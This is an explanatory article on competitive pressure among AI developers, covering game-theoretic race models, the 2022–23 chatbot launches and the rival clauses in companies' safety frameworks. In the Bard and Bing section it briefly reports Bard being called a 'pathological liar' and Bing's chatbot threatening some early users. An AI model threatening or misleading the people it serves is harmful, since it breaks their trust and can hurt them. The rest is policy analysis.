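# Competitive pressure to deploy powerful AI: companies, individuals and the problem of holding back

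## What does it mean to be pushed into deploying AI by a rival?

Competitive pressure to deploy AI arises when a company or a person would rather wait, but a rival has gone ahead or seems about to. Researchers usually treat it as a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had all held back. Price wars and industrial pollution can have the same structure.

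At Davos in January 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies described their own position in roughly these terms. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said on one panel that a slightly slower pace might be good for society, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too. In another session, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in work on bigger models if every other big AI company were willing to pause. "I think so," he answered. (The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes Robert Wright's account of her question.) Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, a newsletter report from that week, considered both sessions and concluded that the executives were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would like to slow down but none will do it alone.

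Amodei also said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, and people have since quoted him as if he meant an agreement between rival companies. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), uses the remark that way to introduce its model of two competing firms. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, though, he is talking about an agreement with "geopolitical adversaries", in the context of selling American chips to China. Without those sales, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident the two of them could work it out. Hassabis sounded less sure a few months later. In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, he described a race between companies with a race between the United States and China on top, and he used the phrase "prisoners' dilemma" for the companies themselves.

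An executive who says he would stop if everyone else did has committed to nothing as long as anyone continues. The four biggest AI labs went on to endorse a slower pace in September 2026 (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Eleven weeks later, no new law had followed, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan.

### Acts and competitors

A company holds back when it delays, limits or forgoes something it is able to do. It can put off developing a model, which mostly means training it. It can train a model but not release it to customers, or not use it for work inside the company, such as writing the code for the next model. "Deployment" covers both release and internal use. A company that holds back on one of these activities may still go ahead with the others.

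Three steps that the companies took or proposed in 2026 show the difference between limiting development, release and internal use. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller research runs continued. In July, Semafor reported, Hassabis proposed that developers share each new model with a standards body 30 days before release, though a company could still use the model internally during those 30 days. Amodei's November essay, in Ya Libnan's account, suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Rivals can see a release on the day it happens, but internal use is much harder to observe from outside. A company that worries about a rival's internal use therefore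 has to guess, and may deploy because it wrongly believes that the rival has done so or will.

The competitors differ as well. A frontier developer trains the most capable models of its time. Far more companies only use AI, such as a bank that automates its loan decisions or a law firm that drafts contracts with a chatbot. Individuals also compete with one another for jobs, grades or clients. All of them can feel they have to match their rivals, but some can do far more damage than others. A frontier developer's mistake might affect people all over the world, while a law firm's bad contract mostly hurts the firm and its clients, and a job applicant who relies too heavily on a chatbot mostly hurts himself.

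Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would raise the stakes for everyone on that list. Nobody is known to have built it. In the Stanford conversation, Hassabis said that even artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, was still a few years off. So all the evidence about competitive pressure comes from weaker systems, or from equations and laboratory games meant to represent stronger ones, and we don't yet know whether it applies to superintelligence.

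### Two games that look alike

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each hold back or deploy. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A deploys | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose B promises to hold back and A believes it completely. A gets 3 from holding back and 4 from deploying alone, so A deploys. If A instead thinks B is lying, holding back yields 0 and deploying yields 1, so A still deploys. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't change the outcome, because deploying yields exactly 1 more than holding back whatever A believes about B. A promise helps only if it comes with something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty large enough to push the 4 below 3.

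The 4 might instead be a 2 if the system is so dangerous that a company deploying it alone expects the harm to itself to outweigh the extra market share.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A deploys | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best move is now to do whatever B does. If both hold back, neither has a reason to change course, but unfortunately the same is true if both deploy. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do, and the table shows how confident A must be that B will hold back before A does better by holding back too. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 3p to A, and deploying is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better when 3p > 1 + p, which means p is above one half. A credible promise from B that raises A's confidence from 40 per cent to 60 per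 cent would change A's choice, even with no penalty attached.

This is less reassuring when A has many rivals. If one company deploying is enough to make the others' restraint fail, A has to be confident that all of its rivals will hold back. With seven rivals, each independently 90 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all seven do is about 48 per cent. A would therefore deploy, even though it has a good deal of trust in each of them.

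The standard treatment of these games for AI companies is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all then at OpenAI. They count both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game (also called the Stag Hunt) as collective-action problems. An older definition requires that each party gain from breaking ranks regardless of what the others do, which is true only of the prisoner's dilemma. Their definition requires only that each party gain from breaking ranks given what it expects the others to do. They also point out that the assurance game is easier to solve, because every change that fixes the prisoner's dilemma would fix it too, and some other changes would fix only the assurance game.

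Which game the AI companies are in depends on whether a company that deploys alone does better than it would have done by joining in the restraint, and no executive seems to have answered that in public. The Davos exchange can't settle it, because Chang asked Hassabis to compare a world where everyone pauses with the world as it is, and that comparison is 3 against 1 in both tables. Hassabis's remark at Stanford that "a defector has some advantage" doesn't quite settle it either, because the lone deployer does better than the rival it leaves behind in both tables, by 4 to 0 in one and by 2 to 0 in the other.

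Fudenberg and Koh suggest that which game the companies are in depends on how dangerous the technology has become. In their model, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does while the risk is low relative to the profits from further progress. Once the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If that is right, the same two companies could start in a prisoner's dilemma and later be in an assurance game. They might also disagree about the danger, in which case the worried company has the second table's payoffs and the unworried one has the first table's. The unworried company then deploys, and the worried company, expecting this, deploys too.

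### Who bears the damage

Rivalry by itself doesn't make products dangerous. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the Askell paper, notes that hardly anyone would pay much for a car without working brakes. If a failure hurt only the deployer and its customers, and the customers could judge the risk, competition would often reward the safer company, because buyers would pay it more or leave its careless rival.

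The problem is negative externalities, meaning harm that falls on others and that those who cause it therefore leave out of their decisions. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake fault. A brake failure could have injured pedestrians and other drivers who had never bought a Volkswagen. There are many similar cases in AI. When a court buys software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, a biased estimate hurts the defendant rather than the court.

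Suppose, using made-up figures, that launching three months early earns a company $10 million and adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $3 billion of damage. The expected damage is $30 million, so the early launch makes the world $20 million poorer on average. But if only $500 million of the damage would fall on the company and its customers, the company weighs an expected cost of $5 million against a gain of $10 million, and it launches. It would have waited if the whole $3 billion fell on them. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so the share of the damage it takes into account shrinks as the possible disaster grows.

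Companies face a collective-action problem when acting separately leaves them worse off than joint restraint would, which is what the executives at Davos were claiming. An externality alone doesn't create this problem, since firms that pollute a river may be content to keep doing so. Sellers in a price war do have a collective-action problem, but the price war mostly benefits everybody else, which is why competition law protects it.

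Intense enough competition seems able to erode safety even when no outsider is at risk, so externalities are not the whole explanation. A racing driver takes a corner faster because the others do, even though he is the one who would crash. This matters for individuals and for companies that use AI, whose risks are largely their own. Externalities make the result worse because no one then takes into account the part of the danger that falls on outsiders.

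### What pushes the other way

Three forces already push companies towards safety: customers who prefer safe products, courts that make companies pay for harm, and regulators. Askell and colleagues use them to explain why drug companies don't keep cutting safety to outpace each other, even though they also gain from reaching the market early. In older industries, these forces have together raised the minimum level of safety. Airlines even profit from strict rules, because passengers trust an industry whose accidents governments always investigate.

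Each force is weaker for AI, in their view. Customers can't inspect a large neural network any more than passengers can inspect flight software, and even its developers have trouble predicting how it will fail. Liability works badly when the harm is spread across many people, such as less trust in what they read online, or is too large for any company or insurer to cover. Regulators know less than the companies and act more slowly than the technology changes, and a developer that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. This was the situation in 2019, when hardly any law dealt with AI specifically.

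The same paper lists five factors that make cooperation more likely. Companies "cooperate" in this sense if they keep up an acceptable level of safety work, and they can still compete. Four factors correspond to numbers in the assurance table, and the fifth is p. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's summary.

- High trust: each company is more confident that the others will cooperate, so p itself goes up. Companies can build this by publishing what they spend on safety, for example.
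- Shared upside: joint restraint is worth more. Risk Salon, a series of events where people who work on fraud and compliance at different companies compare notes, seems to run mainly on this shared gain. Raise the 3 to 4, and the confidence that A needs falls from one half to one third.
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates and others don't. Electronics makers had to give up lead solder in order to sell in the European Union, so a maker that clung to lead was no threat to those that had switched. Raising the 0 to one half also brings the bar down to one third.
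- Low advantage: breaking ranks gains less. A manufacturer that departs from the USB standard ends up with a plug that fits almost nothing. Lowering the 2 to 1 has the same effect on the bar.
- Shared downside: it is worse for everyone if nobody cooperates. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the American nuclear industry set up and paid for its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Lowering the 1 to one half brings the bar to one third once more.

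In the prisoner's dilemma, small changes of this kind have no effect. Trust can't help until the payoff for mutual cooperation, now 3, is higher than the payoff for defecting while the other side cooperates, now 4.

Close competition works against several of these factors at once. When two developers are nearly level, a small saving on safety can decide who comes first, so each gains more by cutting back and has more reason to suspect the other of doing so. Askell and colleagues assume that coming first is worth something, but they acknowledge that it may not be. A latecomer can copy the leader's research and wait until the rules are clearer, and some studies of other industries find that latecomers often do better. The researchers say their paper analyses the more pessimistic cases, in which the first company gains at least a moderate advantage. They also note that a company may cut corners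 unintentionally, because it failed to foresee the consequences of investing little in safety.

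## Why would a company race if it fears the result?

If coming first is worth enough, a company may cut back on safety even though a disaster would hurt it as much as anyone. Researchers have modeled this mathematically since at least 2013. They assume that companies understand the danger and act only in their own interest, and calculate how much effort the companies would still put into safety.

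### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which covers its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level, because its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

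A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if its rival won has a high e, even if the two companies' executives like each other.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to it, because that is the chance that its AI works. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. So the runner-up doesn't try to overtake as long as

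(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The runner-up gets half of 0.4, or 0.2, by staying behind. To win, it would need a safety level below 0.2, and its payoff would then be below 0.2 too. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4 and get almost 0.4, more than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind.

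Both teams would be better off if they both chose full safety. The leader would still win and would get 1 instead of 0.4, while the runner-up would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the runner-up could then lower its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8. The leader knows this, so it doesn't choose full safety.

The leader is safer when its lead is bigger or enmity is lower. With the lead still at 0.2, halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use this to argue for a scheme in which every developer promises to give away part of any enormous profits, so that a team loses less by being beaten. If the winner donates a fraction τ of the profits, and the teams regard a donation as d times as bad as a disaster, the scheme multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). Donating half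 the profits with d at 0.4 would lower enmity from 0.5 to about 0.31 and raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.64. Both teams would gain, with the leader's payoff rising from 0.40 to 0.51 and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.35. The difficulty, which Bova and colleagues acknowledge, is that the winner might be powerful enough to break the promise.

### Why it can be dangerous to know where you stand

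In Armstrong's model, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. This may seem surprising, because teams that knew more about each other wouldn't be racing against imaginary rivals.

Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The paper's formulas then give these risks of disaster:

- 0 per cent if neither team knows any capabilities.
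- 33 per cent if each team knows only its own.
- 42 per cent if each team knows both.

A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities has to plan for the average race, in which cutting safety a little rarely changes who wins. If it learns that it is weak, it has more reason to cut safety, because it will probably lose otherwise. If two teams learn that they are nearly level, they also learn that a small cut would decide the race, which neither could have known before. Δ, the gap between them, is then close to 0, so the leader's safety level, Δ/e, is also close to 0.

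Either of the last two cases can be the safer one. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams can also endanger everyone if their capabilities are close. As the range of capabilities widens, it becomes very unlikely that every team is weak, so keeping capabilities private becomes much safer than making them public. But if the range is narrow and enmity is low, making them public can be safer. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent when they know both. The risk is still lowest, at 50 per cent, when they know neither.

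*Information Hazards in AI Races* reports that other researchers have found that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. A developer that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and create more risk than if it had known the truth. One that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. So the effect probably depends on what the companies learn. News that a rival is a month behind could be much worse than news that it is three years behind.

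### Racing towards something with negative value

In Armstrong's model, having more competitors can also increase the risk. When enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 2 and everything is public, the risk is 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five, because the best two teams are usually closer in capability when there are more teams. But adding teams reduces the risk when each team knows only its own capability and the range of capabilities is wide. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

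*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. In the model, when the industry's total resources stay fixed but are split among more firms, the firms put more of that total into speed, and the risk of doom if someone reaches AGI goes up.

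Comparing a monopolist with a firm that has many rivals suggests why a company would race even if it fears the result. A monopolist has nobody to beat, so moving faster only gets it the technology sooner. But if ten equal firms compete, and each firm's safety work protects only the system it builds, that work helps a firm only if it wins, which has a one-in-ten chance. Spending on speed could take a win from any of its nine rivals.

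Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

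A company that fears the result may still race because staying out while a rival builds AGI can be even worse for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winner makes $100 billion if all goes well, a catastrophe costs every firm $200 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent. Even the winner would then expect to lose $80 billion (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 200), so every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it expects to lose $120 billion, since it would share the cost of a catastrophe and has no chance of the prize. Entering with an even chance of winning reduces that expected loss to $100 billion, so the firm enters.

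That calculation leaves out the extra danger the firm creates by entering. If its entry raises the chance of catastrophe from 60 to 65 per cent, it still does better by entering. Above the break-even point of 68 per cent, it should stay out even for selfish reasons. "They'll do it anyway" is therefore a good argument only if the firm's participation adds little to the risk. The argument also requires a catastrophe that hits bystanders as hard as participants. A firm that faces only lawsuits or a ruined reputation can avoid them by staying out.

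In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also lowers the risk of doom, because firms that expect to gain from AGI put enough of the extra money into safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk. Restricting computing power might therefore reduce the risk when many firms compete but increase it when few do.

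Dziuda and her co-authors are fairly optimistic about commitments. UChicago Harris reports that if one company can convince its rivals that it will go more slowly and spend more on safety, the rivals should slow down too. How much they would slow down matters a great deal, and the most detailed of the three models gives a discouraging result.

### Three reasons to hurry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three AI labs during a "takeoff period", which runs roughly from AI that can take over a lab's programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. Each lab spends 5 per cent of its computing power on safety and divides the rest between research on more capable AI and serving customers. More capability research shortens the takeoff, which leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger.

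A catastrophe caused by any of the three labs wipes out all of them. Otherwise, each lab keeps its business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a given rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55 per cent of the time.

Under these assumptions, waiting one more month reduces a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75 per cent. Ordinary discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this, because money is worth less if it comes later. The other 2.5 points come from competition, because waiting gives the other labs a better chance at the prize.

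When one lab waits, all three become safer, but the lab counts only the benefit to itself, which is a third of the total. This is the hazard externality. It means that the total benefit of a month's delay has to be three times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent, before a racing lab will accept it. Gan writes this threshold as

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, discounting accounts for 0.25 points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

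If one rule set the same research share for all the labs, they would lose only the 0.25 per cent by waiting, because none would fall behind the others, and they would count the full benefit. Suppose the chance of getting through takeoff without a catastrophe is 25 per cent. Racing labs would wait another month only if doing so raised that chance to about 27 per cent, whereas under the common rule a rise to 25.06 per cent would be enough.

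| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
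| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan's payoff formula also implies that the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, at least if they can choose only between the racing pace and the pace of the common rule. With the value of the business that each surviving lab keeps as the unit, each lab expects about 0.5 if all three race and about 1.6 if all three go slowly. But a lab that races against two slow ones expects about 2.2, and a lab that goes slowly against two racers expects about 0.3. Each lab therefore expects more from racing, whatever the other two do. If the prize went to a lab at random, a lone racer would expect only about 1.2 and would do better to go slowly too.

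Whether the contest is the main problem depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counted all the danger its own research adds, the chance would be 33 per cent with the contest still in place, and removing the contest would close only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The contest adds only 2.5 points to what a lab itself loses by waiting, but this grows to 7.5 points because the lab ignores two thirds of the benefit.

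These shares also depend on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 per cent. The contest then accounts for 44 per cent of the gap on average, and the hazard externality accounts for the larger part.

The last two rows of the table support the claim that more companies make a race more dangerous, but Gan starts from different assumptions than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power and assumes that the total danger at any given pace stays the same. If each new lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each lab might do less research as the number of labs grows, because the pressure from the contest peaks at three labs. The total danger still rises as labs are added, at least up to the five that Gan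 tries.

### What would slow the labs down

If one of the three labs in Gan's model keeps to the 0.06 per cent pace whatever the others do, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar share of the possible reduction. If the lab cuts its research to 10 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe is 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three did the same.

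An 18-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe matters, and Dziuda and her co-authors are right, in this case, that the rivals slow down. But the careful lab would arrive more than 40 months after the others, and under the contest formula its chance of the prize would fall from a third to about 2 per cent at most. It wouldn't work either if all three labs merely promised to keep to the slow pace, since each would gain by breaking the promise.

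Open publication does much better. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would also speed up all of them equally, so each lab would face the same trade-off as the whole industry when deciding whether to do more. Gan finds that the labs would then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable a rival is, and so how close the race is, but they can't use what the rival knows, and the race continues. Gan's labs get the discoveries themselves, which ends the race. Real publication would share much less. A lab that published after three months would keep a three-month head start, and it could keep its best work secret.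 Foreign rivals could also read everything published, which Gan doesn't consider. Releasing an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, wouldn't end the race either if the lab kept back the methods that produced it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Without a limit, each lab in Gan's model still gains as much by arriving early, so the accord doesn't slow the race, though it could make it safer. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising research to 75 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent.

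Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it were 25 per cent more productive and the labs stayed at their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 per cent. But the labs would speed up in response, so it would fall only to 66 per cent. Gan doesn't model how the audits would work, so we can't tell from these figures whether the Accord would achieve that 25 per cent gain.

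### How much the numbers can tell us

The 18 months in the comparison "18 months against 69" are an assumption, not a prediction. The 75 per cent is also an assumption, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest so that the model gives that result. The calculation shows what the common rule would do if all these assumptions held. Nobody has measured how much a month's head start improves a real AI company's chances.

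The results are quite sensitive to that number. If the contest is half as strong, the racing labs take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent. If it is twice as strong, they take 15 months and the chance is 81 per cent. Under the common rule, the chance is 6 per cent either way, so coordination greatly reduces the risk in both cases. But how hard companies would race without coordination is very uncertain.

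The model in this form might not work for people who think AI is much less dangerous. Surveys of AI researchers find median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for the chance of a catastrophe, though Gan's figure should be higher than estimates that include slower takeoffs, because it is for a full-speed one. When the risk is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest makes the labs choose a research share of 50 per cent, because discounting and the hazard externality already lead them to choose a higher one. The labs would then race even without a prize to compete for.

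The 69-month figure is also somewhat doubtful. It maximises the labs' combined payoff, which leaves out both harm to everyone else and what people would lose by waiting nearly six years for better AI. The fourth row of the table also shows that most of the benefit depends on a long delay. A rule that could hold for only a year would leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe, even if every lab obeyed it.

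A more basic objection is that companies decide their pace more than once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) raise this objection to Armstrong's and Bueno de Mesquita's models in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. It also applies to Gan's model, in which each lab picks a research share and sticks to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, where rivals can observe and respond to each other, a high enough risk can rule out racing altogether.

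### What if safety also sells?

In all three models, safety slows development and brings no benefit. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected to Armstrong's model on roughly these grounds, arguing that teams wouldn't cut safety to nothing because their AI needs some of it to be useful in the real world.

If customers' preference for safe products restores half the score that a team loses by taking precautions, the team's score in the model becomes c − s/2. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the runner-up can then overtake only if its safety level is at least 0.4 below the leader's, instead of 0.2. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. If customers' preference restores all of the lost score, no team gains by cutting safety, and the race is no longer dangerous.

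Customers may not pay for the right kind of safety. A bank will pay more for a system that doesn't leak its clients' data. It has much less reason to pay for a lower chance of a worldwide catastrophe, because its own purchase hardly changes that chance and everyone else gets nearly all the benefit. The buyer ignores the same externality as the seller. So demand for safe products could be strong and still do little about the danger in these models, except where work that protects the customer also reduces that danger. Better methods for making an AI follow instructions might do both.

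Demand for safety also differs between buyers. CNAS (2026), an American think tank that studies security policy, divides the AI market into businesses, consumers, governments and the AI companies' own internal use, and notes that demand for safety and security depends on the customers' incentives. Internal use is the most worrying because when a company uses a new model to help build the next one, no outside buyer can refuse an unsafe product, and because this use speeds up the race the most.

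In Gan's model, serving customers earns a lab nothing, so a lab that could choose its safety share would move all the computing power it uses for customers into safety. Gan prevents this by fixing the share at 5 per cent. Real companies can spend more than that on safety, but they also need revenue, and a company that neglects its customers might not survive long enough to win any prize. A model that included both the choice of safety share and revenue from customers would need an assumption about how much safety customers want, and there is little evidence on that so far.

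## Have AI companies lowered their own standards because of rivals?

In the models, a company cuts back on safety when a rival is close. The best-known real case began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had been keeping a similar chatbot from the public for a year and a half, and it released one within four months of ChatGPT's release.

### ChatGPT, Bard and Bing

OpenAI had also held back in the past. In 2019 it delayed the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for about nine months because it feared misuse. By the autumn of 2022 it had trained a much stronger model, GPT-4, and planned to release it early the next year. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that managers told staff in mid-November to get a chatbot ready using an older model instead. ChatGPT went public 13 days later. According to Roose's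 sources, OpenAI did this partly because some executives worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, and partly because they wanted feedback from users to improve GPT-4.

Google had announced its chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had given the public only a restricted demonstration. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company was moving more conservatively than a start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation. Later that month, Grant and Metz (2022) reported in the New York Times article *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* that management had declared an internal emergency. By January, the newspaper reported, Google had said in an internal presentation that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take and speed up its ethics reviews through a fast track called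 Green Lane.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft unveiled one for its search engine, Bing. Google opened Bard to the public in March. Alba and Love (2023) reported in Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* that one employee who tried Bard before the launch had called it a pathological liar. They also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the team that reviewed such products, had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had told senior leaders about the risks and that they had approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

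Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, within a day in 2016, after users got it to post racist messages. The New York Times article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, 2023) quoted an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product would be the long-term winner. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Bing's chatbot threatened some of its early users, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges.

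Google's is the clearest of these cases, because it had the technology all along and changed its mind only after a competitor acted, but rivalry may not be the whole explanation. Millions of people were happy to use ChatGPT even though it made things up, which suggested that the risk to Google's reputation was smaller than Dean had thought. A company with no fear of losing customers might have reached the same conclusion, though probably not as quickly. The damage was also modest and fell largely on Google, whose parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day when an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope. The episode shows that a rival can make a company hurry, but it doesn't show that the company would hurry as much with a system it thought could kill people.

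### What the companies' rules allow

Since 2023 the main developers have published safety frameworks, policies that set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone build biological weapons. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

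Anthropic's promise was never unconditional. The 2023 version had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. In a footnote added in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

Other companies adopted similar terms. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, from the same month, refers less explicitly to rivals, but it reserves its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A Meta model arguably wouldn't meet that condition if a competitor had already released one that could do the same thing.

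The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company published that April. It applies when a rival releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards. A High system makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, where severe means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical one opens up a new kind of route. OpenAI may then reduce its own safeguards, but only if it

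- has rigorously confirmed what the rival did,
- judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk,
- announces the change publicly, and
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to prove it.

A less conspicuous passage in the same document, with no such list attached, makes the "baseline risk" from other companies' models one of the factors OpenAI's internal advisory group considers when deciding whether a new model's safeguards are good enough. A careless rival could therefore affect an ordinary decision to deploy even if OpenAI never invoked the clause.

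Unlike Meta, OpenAI compares a model's biological dangers with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 can only change how OpenAI responds to the danger, not how dangerous it considers its own model. Critics doubt that the framework binds the company much. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about the 2025 version, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it handles the level of assurance that safeguards must provide.

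Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the general pledge to pause and divided its safeguards into those the company plans to adopt whatever others do and those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide safeguards on its own. The remaining pledge covers only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. For these, it promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs.

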